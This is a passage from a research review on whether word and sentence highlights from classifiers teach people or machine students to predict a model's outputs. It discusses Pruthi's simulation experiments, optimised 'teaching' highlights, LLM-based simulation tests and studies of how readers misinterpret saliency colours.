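Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no such loss among 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read several documents about a business problem, then wrote an email to their boss diagnosing it and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without it, including one about the problem's root cause.

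The assistant raised the quality of the emails by 1.24 standard deviations among less-educated participants and by 0.83 among more-educated ones. Without it, the less-educated group still did 0.17 standard deviations better than its control group, while the more-educated group's gain was smaller and not significant. Follow-up scores were substantially higher only among people who had used the assistant heavily and sustained their own effort, though here too people had sorted themselves into these groups.

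The two results can be reconciled because the tests differed. The fraction test used new problems, which required a skill that people might have practised less. The business follow-up asked about the problem people had just worked on, so someone who had read the assistant's diagnosis could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues treat the follow-up as a check on whether people had merely handed the task over, not as a general test of skill. Judging a new review without highlights is more like solving new fraction problems.

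### Lost practice or worked examples?

There are two main accounts of how help affects learning. On the lost-practice account, people learn by doing the work, so help that does it for them takes away the chance to learn. On the worked-example account, beginners don't yet know how to do the work, so they learn more from studying a good solution than from struggling alone.

Trattner's model, published in October 2026, makes the disagreement fairly precise. It concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim and then read a correct explanation. An item adds one unit of strength to what they remember if they checked the evidence before reading the explanation, and only a fraction ε of a unit if they did not. If people check a share q of n items, and we ignore forgetting, the total is

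n × (q + (1 − q) × ε)

For example, a person who checks all 20 practice items gains 20 units. If a visible answer leads someone to check only a quarter of them, that person gains 6.5 units when ε is 0.1 and 17 units when ε is 0.8. The lost-practice account depends on ε being small. Trattner accepts that a small ε is least plausible for novices, who can learn well from worked examples. The paper contains simulations but no new experiment, so the size of ε is an open question.

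The lost-practice account predicts that highlights will harm learning most when they appear before people answer, because people can add up the colours instead of reading the review. Once the highlights are removed, these people should do worse than people who never had them. Highlights shown after an answer should do little harm, since the person has already tried to answer without them. The account also predicts that people will learn more from a classifier they believe to be unreliable, because they will check its output more often.

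The worked-example account predicts that highlights will help beginners in particular, and will help more if learners explain to themselves how the marked words lead to the label. Highlights may support this self-explanation less well than other worked examples do. A worked fraction problem shows each step, so the reader can follow why it is valid. Highlights show which words counted, but the reader has to guess why they counted and how they combined.

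A highlight can also make checking easier instead of replacing it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people solving mazes received an AI's answer either alone or with its proposed path highlighted. On hard mazes, people who saw the path were less likely to accept wrong answers. They could follow the path and see whether it worked, but a reader of a hotel review can't check in the same way whether the word "my" is a sign of a fake. The path stayed on screen, so this experiment doesn't measure learning either.

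The existing evidence on text highlights doesn't clearly favour either account. In the editing experiment, people could see the highlights while they worked, which is when lost practice should do the most harm, yet no group did reliably worse than its control group at test. But the gains that remained from highlights alone were smaller than one would expect if highlights were good worked examples.

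A direct comparison would give one group highlights before each guess, another group the same highlights after each guess, and a third group none, then test everyone on unmarked reviews. If seeing highlights before guessing deprives people of practice, the first group should do worst. If highlights work as examples for beginners, both highlight groups should beat the third.

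## Can a machine learn from highlights?

People who studied highlighted reviews became little or no better at predicting the classifier's outputs. The highlights may contain little that applies to other texts, or they may contain plenty that people can't learn from a few dozen examples. Researchers can help separate these explanations by training a machine student, a program that learns to copy another model's predictions, on thousands of highlighted reviews. If the highlights don't help the student either, the first explanation is more likely.

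Pruthi and colleagues built such students in the paper that also reported the small human study in which random highlights scored highest. They compare the student to a graduate school applicant who studies past applications and the committee's decisions to predict the next decision. Reasons attached to the past decisions are useful if they make the applicant's predictions more accurate.

### Copying a teacher

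The method has four steps:

1. Fit a classifier, called the teacher. For film reviews, this was a BERT model that judged 93.5% of reviews correctly.
2. Run the teacher on new reviews, record its labels, and highlight the top 10% of words in each review according to one attribution method.
3. Fit one student to the reviews and the teacher's labels, and another to the same reviews and labels with the highlights added.
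4. Have both students predict the teacher's labels on further reviews, which have no highlights.

Each student is scored on simulation accuracy, which here means the share of the teacher's labels it predicts correctly. The learning effect is the second student's accuracy minus the first's, measured with programs instead of people.

Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations that a person could read, such as marked words. Otherwise, the most informative explanation would in principle be a full list of the teacher's internal weights, which a student could copy.

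### Two ways to use a highlight

A reader can look at a marked word, but a program needs a rule for what to do with it. The first rule, attention regularisation, adds a penalty to the error that the student tries to minimise during fitting:

total = prediction error + λ × KL(α_exp ‖ α_student)

Here α_exp spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted words and gives almost none to the rest, α_student is the student's own attention, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first:

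KL = Σ_j α_exp,j × ln(α_exp,j / α_student,j)

Take a 200-word review with 20 highlighted words, each of which gets a weight of 0.05. If the student spreads its attention evenly over the review, each word gets 0.005 and the penalty is ln 10, or 2.3. If half of the attention falls evenly on the highlighted words, the penalty drops to ln 2, or 0.7. It reaches zero when all of it does. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would push attention away from the highlights if the program were minimising the total. This is presumably a slip.)

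Multitask learning gives the student a second job, which is to predict which words the teacher's explanation marks:

L = −Σ_i [ log p(y_i | x_i) + log p(e_i | x_i) ]

The first term rewards the student for predicting the teacher's label y for review x, and the second rewards it for predicting the highlights e. The two tasks share most of the network, so the student can also use what it learns about finding important words to choose the label.

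### Attention taught the student, LIME did not

The table shows the percentage of unmarked film reviews on which a BERT student matched the teacher. The column headings give the number of training reviews.

| Highlights during fitting | Attention regularisation, 1,000 | Attention regularisation, 2,000 | Multitask, 4,000 | Multitask, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
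| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

The trivial highlights test whether a method can score well just by revealing the teacher's label. They mark the first tenth of a review's words when the label is positive and the next tenth when it is negative, so they contain no information about how the teacher classifies the review. With 1,000 reviews, they lowered the student's score by almost nine points because they drew its attention to the opening words, whatever those words were.

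Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial highlights never beat having none, but one of their results contradicts this. They also fitted a BiLSTM, an older type of network, without an attention mechanism. With 4,000 reviews, its predictions matched the teacher's 71.1% of the time without highlights, 75.8% with random ones, 77.4% with trivial ones and 78.1% with attention highlights. Attention highlights therefore added 7.0 points over no highlights but only 2.3 over random ones, so most of the gain can't come from information about which words mattered to the teacher. Training on a second task may have made the fitting more stable.

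The BiLSTM student, which has no attention, also did better with attention highlights than with LIME's. This weakens the objection that attention highlights may have an unfair advantage with students that use attention themselves. The order of the methods was fairly stable. Across all pairings of students and fitting rules, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

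LIME's failure is harder to interpret. The researchers gave it only two altered copies of a review per word, or 400 for a 200-word review, and Nguyen had found LIME's rankings rough with 500. Yet LIME came first when they checked how much the teacher depended on the highlighted words. Deleting LIME's words changed the teacher's output by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for integrated gradients. Pruthi and colleagues point out that this check favours LIME, because LIME also works by deleting words. Even so, highlights can apparently identify words that matter in one review but teach a student little about the next.

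### Learning the teacher or learning the task?

Pruthi and colleagues balanced the teacher's right and wrong labels for their human participants, but they don't describe doing so for the machine students. A student that knew the true sentiment of every review but nothing about the teacher would have matched the teacher's labels about 93.5% of the time. The rise in agreement from 91.5% to 93.9% with 1,000 reviews could therefore come mostly from predicting sentiment better.

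The results with 8,000 reviews are better evidence about the teacher itself. The teacher gets 6.5% of reviews wrong. The student trained with highlights matched it on 96.6% of reviews, so it must have reproduced at least 3.1 of those 6.5 percentage points, or nearly half of the teacher's mistakes. The student without highlights matched it on 94.9%, which requires reproducing only about a fifth of them. These figures assume that the teacher was equally accurate on the students' test reviews. They are also minimums, so the true difference between the students could be larger or smaller, but some knowledge of the teacher's errors probably did carry over.

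### Why the gains shrink

On film reviews, a BERT student gained most from highlights drawn by people. Readers of an existing collection had marked the passages that would encourage someone to see the film or discourage them from seeing it. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation towards these passages raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The gain was 4.1 points with 900 reviews and 2.9 with 1,200. When Pruthi and colleagues removed marks at random, accuracy tended to fall as more were removed, so the student was using what the marks highlighted.

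These figures show that a program can learn from good highlights. But people supplied both the labels and the highlights, so the program was learning to judge reviews as people do.

Highlights give a student model information that it could otherwise learn from more examples. The label on a 200-word review is the answer to one yes-or-no question and doesn't show which words were responsible. A choice of 20 of those words can carry as much information as about 90 yes-or-no answers, although much of it will be useless for predicting anything else. A student with few reviews can't tell whether "dreadful" or "popcorn" made a review negative, and a highlight shows which word did. After thousands of reviews, the student has seen "popcorn" with both labels and "dreadful" mostly with one, so the highlight adds little. The student also has less room to improve once it is nearly always right.

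In a separate question-answering task, highlights from the teacher model added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. On film reviews, however, the gain from attention highlights was slightly larger with 2,000 reviews than with 1,000.

On this account, highlights should be especially helpful to people, who see only 20 or 40 reviews. But even the smallest of these experiments used hundreds of examples, so the machine results don't show what highlights can teach from 20. Gains as small as the machines' would also be hard to detect in a human experiment. With 1,000 reviews, attention highlights added 2.4 points for the BERT student, a gain that Pruthi's small human study would very probably have missed.

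### Highlights designed to teach

Researchers can use student models to improve highlights as well as to compare them. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022) does this with two nested optimisation problems. The inner problem fits a student to the teacher's labels and the current highlights. The outer problem adjusts the highlights so that the student does better on reviews without highlights.

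In symbols, θ stands for the student's parameters, φ for the settings of the program that makes the highlights, S for the student and T for the teacher:

θ*(φ) = argmin_θ E_fit[ L_sim(S_θ(x), T(x)) + β × L_expl(S_θ, φ, x) ]

φ* = argmin_φ E_held-out[ L_sim(S_θ*(φ)(x), T(x)) ]

L_sim penalizes the student for disagreeing with the teacher, which never changes. L_expl penalizes the student for paying attention to words other than the highlighted ones, and β sets the strength of that penalty. (The full version also tunes how the program reads off the student's attention.) The outer line contains no highlights, so leaking a label through them doesn't help. The settings φ are good only if they produce a student that predicts well without highlights.

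For film reviews, φ consisted of 48 mixing weights, one for each of the teacher's attention heads. Each head produces its own set of attention weights, and the highlights were a weighted mixture of these sets. The method learned the mixing weights and set many of them to zero. Solving the inner problem from scratch for every φ would take far too long, so the program repeatedly updates the student by one step, works out how changing the highlights would affect the student's next step, and adjusts φ accordingly.

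The table gives the median simulation accuracy of five students, in percent.

| Highlights during fitting | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads averaged | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Attention, optimised for teaching | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

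A student with 500 reviews and optimised highlights did better than one with 2,000 unmarked reviews. This is the strongest evidence that highlights can contain a lot of useful information for a machine. But the student may have learned to judge sentiment rather than to imitate the teacher. The teacher was right about 91% of the test reviews, so a student that was merely very good at sentiment would also have agreed with it on about 91% of them. The optimised highlights also benefited from feedback on additional reviews, although 48 mixing weights can't have stored much of it.

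Integrated gradients helped Pruthi and colleagues' student models but lowered accuracy here with 1,000 and 2,000 reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this may be because they gave the student a weight for every word, whereas Pruthi and colleagues kept only the top tenth. A ranking of attribution methods therefore depends partly on how the student is engineered, which has no counterpart in a human reader.

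The paper also reports that people found the optimised highlights more natural. For film reviews, the evidence is how well the highlights agreed with passages that readers had already marked. The optimised highlights scored 0.73, the average of all heads 0.68 and integrated gradients 0.53, where chance is about 0.5. The user study used images rather than reviews. Three volunteers, graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, ranked four explanations of how a model had classified an image by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision themselves. They ranked the optimised explanations first.

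Both comparisons measure plausibility. Nobody studied the optimised highlights and then predicted the teacher's output without them, so it is still unknown whether highlights designed to teach a network can also teach a person.

### Language models as students

More recent work uses large language models as students, which need no fitting. They answer after reading instructions, examples and explanations in a prompt, much as a participant would. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven language models replace the participants in a finished study of two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, but their agreement with people varied with the model and with details such as memory. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) criticizes this work for covering a single study in a single domain, and extends the comparison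 to 14 models and five human studies. Agreement again varied by model and task.

The test in *ConSim* (2025) is the closest to the hotel-review experiments. In the version that Poché and colleagues repeated and extended in September 2026, a language model sees 20 texts with a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts. In one condition, the explanation is a score for each word, which is a numerical highlight.

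These word scores barely helped the four small open models tested. Only Qwen improved significantly, Gemma and Phi-4 showed no clear gain, and Llama got significantly worse. Poché and colleagues also compared ten attribution methods using Qwen. LIME scored highest, but its lead over any other method was at most 0.4 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. In Pruthi's experiments with BERT students, LIME had ranked near the bottom.

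The likely reason is that the language models solved the task themselves instead of simulating the classifier. On film reviews, when they knew only the class names, their answers matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, which is what someone would score by ignoring it. Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output, even where Qwen would disagree, generally lowered its scores.

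Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" is meant to prevent this shortcut, but explanations can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché's dummy explanation, which did this, raised accuracy over no explanation by only 0.2 points when the names were visible, but by 13.8 points when they were hidden, 2.2 points more than the best real method. Replacing the names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, since related words also identify a class. Highlights could reveal the classes in the same way, because a highlighted "hilarious" beside "Class_1" suggests that Class_1 is the positive class.

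Poché and colleagues recommend including a dummy of this kind in every such test, using several language models, and choosing tasks the models can't already do. The models they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning. Stronger models may use explanations better, but they may also be better at solving the task directly, which would make the shortcut a bigger problem.

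### Words or sentences?

Highlighting a single word doesn't show how it relates to the rest of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks a claim against evidence. Single-word highlights can't show that a name in the claim mattered because the same name appears in the evidence. An earlier experiment, in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), highlighted pairs of phrases that worked together. Machine students did best with these pairs in nine of 12 comparisons, but they also had the highlights when tested, so the gains include direct help from the highlights during the test.

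*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares words and sentences as explanations of a model's answers. Three language models answered questions about short passages, and an attribution method found the word or sentence that most influenced each answer. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with or without seeing the explanation of the first answer. In the second, the researchers trained a small model to imitate each of the three, with or without explanations during training, and tested it without any.

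The table shows the change in exactly matching answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Word, available at test | Sentence, available at test | Word, fitting only | Sentence, fitting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.3 | 16.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Mistral | −1.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.6 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Sentences helped a good deal when they were given to the predictor, but the fitted student learned nothing from them. Their content mattered, since randomly chosen sentences gave a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama. The gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9 when DeepSeek-R1 was the predictor.

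The prompts printed in the paper may explain the contrast. They include the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gives GPT-5 mini some of the text that the second question is about. The fitted student already had the whole passage, so the same sentence gave it no new text, and it apparently learned little about the model from the sentence.

Step-by-step reasoning written by the models did help the fitted student, with gains of 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. A highlighted sentence only shows where one answer came from, while a chain of reasoning can demonstrate a procedure, such as checking whether the passage mentions the subject of the question and declining to answer if it doesn't.

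### Can machine students stand in for people?

Pruthi and colleagues found that machine students did best with attention highlights, but their human study found no significant difference between attention, LIME and random words. Sun and colleagues cite this paper for their claim that automated simulation tests correlate strongly with human studies, but it doesn't support that claim.

The results for people and machines agree on one small point. In the hotel-review editing experiment, integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were on screen, and LIME did not. Integrated gradients also did better than LIME with Pruthi's machine students. But this compares only two methods, and people's gain from integrated gradients was barely significant. The results with Poché's language models did not show the same order.

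The student models also differ from people in ways that affect the result. Attention regularisation specifies exactly how a BERT student should use each mark and enforces this over hundreds of reviews. A person who sees "Chicago" in red has to decide what the mark means, often invents a reason for it, and may have forgotten it three reviews later. Language models read highlights more like people do, but they have already learned so much about common tasks that they can ignore the explanations.

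Experiments with machine students can show that a set of highlights contains something learnable. The attention highlights in Pruthi's experiments did, and the optimised ones contained considerably more. The poor results in people therefore can't all be due to uninformative highlights, though LIME's may have been nearly uninformative. Machine students are also a cheap way to screen methods before a human study. A method that teaches several kinds of student nothing is a poor candidate for teaching people from twenty examples, although people might still learn from it by using knowledge that the students lack.

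Pruthi and colleagues trained their machine students on hundreds or thousands of reviews but their human participants on only 40. The hotel reviews would suit a matched comparison, because people have few useful preconceptions about which reviews are fake. Researchers could first test how well language models do from the class names alone, then show them the same twenty reviews and highlights that Arora's participants saw. If the highlights helped the models but not the people, the obstacle would more likely be human memory or interpretation. If they helped neither, twenty highlighted reviews may be too few.

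## What do people read into highlighted words?

A highlight shows which words influenced the classifier and how strongly, but not why, so readers have to supply the reason themselves. For example, if "my" is dark red in a fake hotel review, one reader might decide that fake reviews talk a lot about the writer and start looking for "I" and "me". Another might decide that fake reviews mention relatives and look for "husband". A third might think the highlight is a glitch and ignore it. These readers would judge the next review differently, even though they all saw the same correct highlight. The students who thought aloud during Lai and colleagues' tutorial invented reasons like these to help them remember the words.

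Readers also have to guess why words are highlighted. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people mark text for many purposes, such as memorising it, summarising it or flagging a surprise. Someone who takes a classifier's highlights for a summary will assume that the marked words were enough to produce the label, when they may be only the largest of many contributions.

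### Colour matters most, but word length matters too

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read the strength of highlighting correctly. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in shades of red. People rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a model judging sentiment. The shades were random and differed from person to person. If people read the colours accurately, their ratings should depend only on the shade.

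The shade mattered by far the most. Its F statistic, which compares the variation a factor explains with the noise, was 729, while no other property of the word, sentence or session had one above 5. Several of these other properties still had significant effects, which the researchers looked for again in a study of 25 German speakers who rated words for a fact-checking model and in a study of 60 people who saw real scores from integrated gradients.

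| Factor | Effect on rated importance in the first study | Found in German? | Found with real scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Rises up to about eight letters, then falls | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | yes | no |
| Place in the session | Higher later in the session | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade within its sentence | Lower when other words are darker | no | yes |
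| Emotional strength of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | not tested | no |

Longer words seem more important, probably because they have a larger coloured area. This is a problem for the hotel reviews, where short words such as "my", "I" and "be" point towards fake.

Capitalisation produced one such distortion in the German study. Participants rated a word that began with a capital letter about a quarter of a point higher than a lower-case word with the same colour. They rated a word entirely in capitals about one point higher, though that estimate is very uncertain.

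The effect of emotional words suggests that people partly rated how much a word would matter to them. One participant saw a full stop in red, didn't understand why it would be important, and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". A reader like this judges the highlights by their own idea of a sensible classifier, and will miss the cues they don't already know.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study, where each person saw 50 sentences with each display. One replaced the colours with a bar above each word, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Every bar had the same width, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other adjusted the colours using a statistical model fitted to the first study's ratings. If u(s, x) is the importance people are predicted to see in shade s, given the word's length and other properties x, then the bias is

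b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

where x_ref is a neutral reference case. The program lightens a word with a positive bias and darkens one with a negative bias. It goes round the sentence repeatedly, because changing one shade alters the rank of the others. This removed the drift in ratings over the session, but it replaced the word-length distortion with a different one that was just as large. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. People still judged words relative to their neighbours in the bar charts, which the researchers had expected to prevent this.

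### Neighbouring words change the reading

The colour of one word can affect how important a neighbouring word looks, as with "New" and "York". *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and the same seven-point question, this time about a fact-checking model. Sixty-four people saw random shades, and 36 others saw real scores from SHAP. The researchers separated neighbours that form a unit with the rated word, such as "ice" and "hockey", from those that are only next to it. A pair counted as a unit only if the words belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often.

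When words were shaded at random, a word of medium shade seemed more important if it formed a unit with a darker word to its left. If the two words were unrelated, the darker one made its neighbour seem less important. When the shading showed SHAP scores, the increase in perceived importance came from the word on the right instead of the left. The researchers suggest that this is because SHAP scores of nearby words depend on each other.

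These effects are small. The F statistic for the word's own shade was 581, while those for neighbours were 1.5 or less, and two of the three significant results only just passed the 0.05 level. The largest neighbour effect spanned about one unit on the statistical model's internal scale. If a rating point covered about two units, as in Schuff and colleagues' first study, that effect would be about half a point at the extremes. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as only a "proof of existence".

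A small leak between neighbouring words could still matter to someone learning how a classifier works. In the phrase "my husband", a dark highlight on "my" may make a pale "husband" seem darker, and the reader may remember the whole phrase as the sign of a fake. But a classifier that only weights single words has no weight for the phrase, and it counts "my" just as heavily in "my room".

### When a correct highlight looks like a mistake

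In reviews of car products, the word "fit" counts towards a negative label because buyers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of negative and positive reviews, and "fit" appears in 3,000 of the negative ones and 1,000 of the positive ones. Three quarters of the reviews containing "fit" are then negative, so the classifier is right to use the word. But a classifier with one weight per word will also count "fit" as negative in a review that says "a perfect fit", where the positive weight of "perfect" outweighs it. Highlighting "fit" as negative in that review is faithful to the classifier, but looks like an error to the reader.

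Some readers treat puzzling highlights as errors. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, had 30 people judge whether medical abstracts belonged to the topic a classifier had assigned. The assigned topic was wrong half the time. Each person judged 12 abstracts with the influential sentences highlighted and the classifier's confidence shown, and 12 without either. One participant concluded that "the system is wrong" when the most influential sentences made no sense. Another stopped using the system after seeing what looked like obvious mistakes. Distrusting a classifier for puzzling highlights is a sensible way to catch a bad one, but it would also lead people to reject a good one that relies on "fit".

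The display invited other misreadings. If the classifier gave a sentence a probability p of belonging to the topic, the strength of its highlight was

max(0, p − 0.5)/0.5

so a sentence at 0.75 got half strength and anything below 0.5 got none. The instructions described blank sentences as containing "no evidence", although some may have counted strongly against the topic. Twelve participants also believed that a darker sentence must contain more relevant keywords, when a single strong word could be enough.

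Accuracy was 63% with the extra information and 60% without it, a difference that was not significant. People also took about 15 seconds longer per abstract. Yet on a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well they understood the system's predictions rose from 3.3 to 5.3, and their confidence rose from 3.7 to 5.2.

Sixteen people said they had used the highlighted sentences to decide what to learn. One noticed that "plasma" is a good sign of the topic hematology. Plasma is part of the blood, so this connection makes sense and should be easy to remember. The study could have roughly measured such learning, because half of the participants used the highlights first and then worked without them on the same 12 topics. But the researchers report only averages over both orders, and with 15 people in each, a modest effect would have been hard to detect anyway.

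### Explaining the word itself

In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, the same three researchers then tested ways to explain puzzling words. They fitted logistic regression classifiers to Amazon reviews in five product categories and picked influential words that predicted an unexpected sentiment or had no obvious one. "Problems" favours a positive label because satisfied buyers write "without any problems". "Minutes" favours a positive label for car products, which take "5 minutes to install", and a negative one for pet supplies, which "broke within minutes". Someone who learned how the classifier uses "minutes" in one of these categories would expect the wrong label in the other.

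The study had 300 participants, 50 in each of six groups, and each participant judged four words. People with no extra information guessed the direction correctly 50% of the time. They both guessed correctly and accepted that the classifier should rely on the word 25% of the time. Random answers would give the same two figures.

The other groups saw one or two of these aids:

- a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word
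- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it
- common phrases containing it, sorted by sentiment.

The pie chart significantly improved guesses about direction because it showed the answer. It did not help people describe realistic ways a reviewer might use the word, and they did not find it more helpful than having no aid. The full reviews helped people describe uses but did not significantly improve their guesses, perhaps because showing equal numbers of reviews on each side hid which use was more common. Phrases improved both guesses and descriptions. Phrases together with the pie chart also made people significantly more willing to accept the word as evidence and improved their opinion of the system.

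An explanation of the word can therefore supply the reason that a highlight leaves out. But all the aids stayed on screen, and most of the uses people described were concrete examples that they could have taken from the phrases or reviews shown. The study doesn't show that anyone would remember why "problems" is a good sign once the aids were gone.

### People prefer reasons to highlights

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 online shoppers whether they preferred highlighted words or written explanations. They showed the shoppers six product reviews, each with highlighted words and a written explanation of why it was real or fake. One explanation was that the reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. Participants compared the two formats on a scale from −2 (highlighting much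 better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

On average, participants favoured the written reasons by 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding and 1.22 for trust. They favoured them by 0.83 even for mental effort, where highlights might have had an advantage. The answers to most of these questions were so closely correlated that they amount to one strong general preference. In their comments, most participants called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary, though a few liked its speed. One asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

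The two formats explained different systems. The highlights came from a trained classifier through layer-wise relevance propagation. ChatGPT wrote the reasons while judging each review itself, following instructions based on interviews with ten people about how they spot fakes. The contradiction about the toy is a good reason to doubt the review, but it is not evidence of what the classifier computed. ChatGPT judged all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness.

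They didn't measure learning either, and how helpful an explanation seems can differ from how much people learn from it. People gave better answers with the pie chart even though it didn't seem helpful to them. The medical highlights did seem helpful, but didn't clearly improve answers. The preference for written reasons is good evidence that people find bare highlights unsatisfying, but it doesn't show whether the reasons would make them better at judging an unmarked review.

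### Two methods, two lessons

The choice of highlighted words also depends on the attribution method. For the film-review classifier that Pruthi and colleagues studied, LIME and integrated gradients overlapped by 16%, so in a 200-word review where each method marks 20 words, they would agree on only about three. LIME overlapped with each of the other six methods by at most 16%, while the closest pair, integrated gradients and a related method called layer conductance, overlapped by 49%.

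Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the researchers gave LIME few altered copies. But two methods can also disagree when both are working properly. For example, an invented classifier might add 0.2 to a film review's score for "superb", and 1 only if the words "not", "to", "be" and "missed" are all present, so that any three of them without the fourth add nothing.

Consider a simplified LIME that deletes each word from half of the copies and weights all copies equally. When "not" is present, the other three words all survive in one copy out of eight, so "not" gets a score of 0.125. Integrated gradients, treating each word as a quantity that rises from 0 to 1, gives it

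∫₀¹ α³ dα = 0.25

Both methods give "superb" a score of 0.2, but LIME shades it the darkest of the five words and integrated gradients the palest. A learner who adds up the scores they have seen would expect the following from new reviews.

| Words in the new review | Classifier's score | Expected after LIME | Expected after integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| not, to, be | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
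| not, to, be, missed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The LIME learner underrates the full phrase. The other learner rates it correctly but badly overrates "not", "to" and "be" in reviews where they mean nothing. Neither set of highlights shows that the four words count only when they appear together, so both learners would need more examples to work this out.

In the real film reviews, both methods found words that mattered to the classifier. When Pruthi and colleagues kept only LIME's words, the classifier's output changed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for the words from integrated gradients and 0.29 for random words. The two methods picked largely different tenths of a review, yet each tenth can come close to reproducing the full output, presumably because reviewers repeat their opinions. A learner can therefore pick up something true from either method and still not recognise the evidence the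 other would have shown.

### Which obstacles could explain weak carry-over?

Misreading the colours is probably not the main reason highlights shown in training help so little at test. Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues measured this misreading one sentence at a time, with the highlight on screen, and found small effects. The logistic regression group in Arora and colleagues' editing experiment also read the highlights well enough to act on them in training, yet lost almost all of its advantage at test. Misreading might still make it harder to remember which words were strongest, but these studies did not test memory.

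Disagreement between methods can't be the general explanation either. The logistic regression highlights were exact, yet they had little lasting effect. Each participant in that experiment also saw only one method, so nobody had to reconcile conflicting highlights. A poor choice of method could explain why the LIME group gained nothing, but not why a gain would fade, since that group had none to lose.

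The missing reason is a better candidate explanation, because without one people have to remember "my" and "Chicago" as arbitrary facts. Qu, Guo and Wang's finding that broader patterns helped people more than words alone supports this, but only for spotting fakes, not for predicting the classifier's output.

People who saw Arora's cue-word list kept most of their editing gain even though the list gave no explanations, which is evidence against giving reasons too much weight. Repetition may explain this, since the same list was available throughout training, while any one highlighted word might appear in only a few reviews. To separate the effect of reasons from that of repetition, an experimenter could show two groups the same highlighted reviews equally often, give one group a short note on why each word counts, and then test both on unmarked reviews.

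## When has highlighting in training worked?

Geology textbooks describe the features that identify each kind of rock. In experiments on feature highlighting, psychologists have people study photographs with these features circled and named, then test whether they can classify unmarked ones. The learners try to name a rock's true category, so the results are more relevant to learning to spot fake reviews than to learning to predict a classifier.

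### Circles helped where captions did not

In *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category* (2019), Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues taught people 12 categories of rock, then asked them to classify both the rocks they had studied and new ones. In the first experiment, people who saw a short caption under each photograph describing the category's key features learned the categories no better than people who saw only the photograph and the category name.

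In the second experiment, the researchers attached the same descriptions to the relevant parts of the photograph. For example, the phrase "rounded fragments cemented together" appeared with a blue circle around the fragments. People trained this way were significantly better at classifying new rocks immediately afterwards, and in the third experiment they were also better two days later. None of the experiments on text highlights tested people after that long a delay.

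Captions and circles appeared in separate experiments, so the contrast between them is less certain than the comparison of each with its own control group. The contrast is plausible, though, because someone who reads "darker swirls and veins" under a photograph of marble still has to find the veins, and may look at the wrong thing.

The training was also long. Kang, Ha and Lee (2023) point out in *When More Is Not Better* that people saw each photograph once with its name and then 24 more times in a practice phase, where they guessed the category and got feedback. The circles appeared only in the feedback. The hotel-review tutorials used the same order, but each review appeared only once.

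### Only reliable features helped

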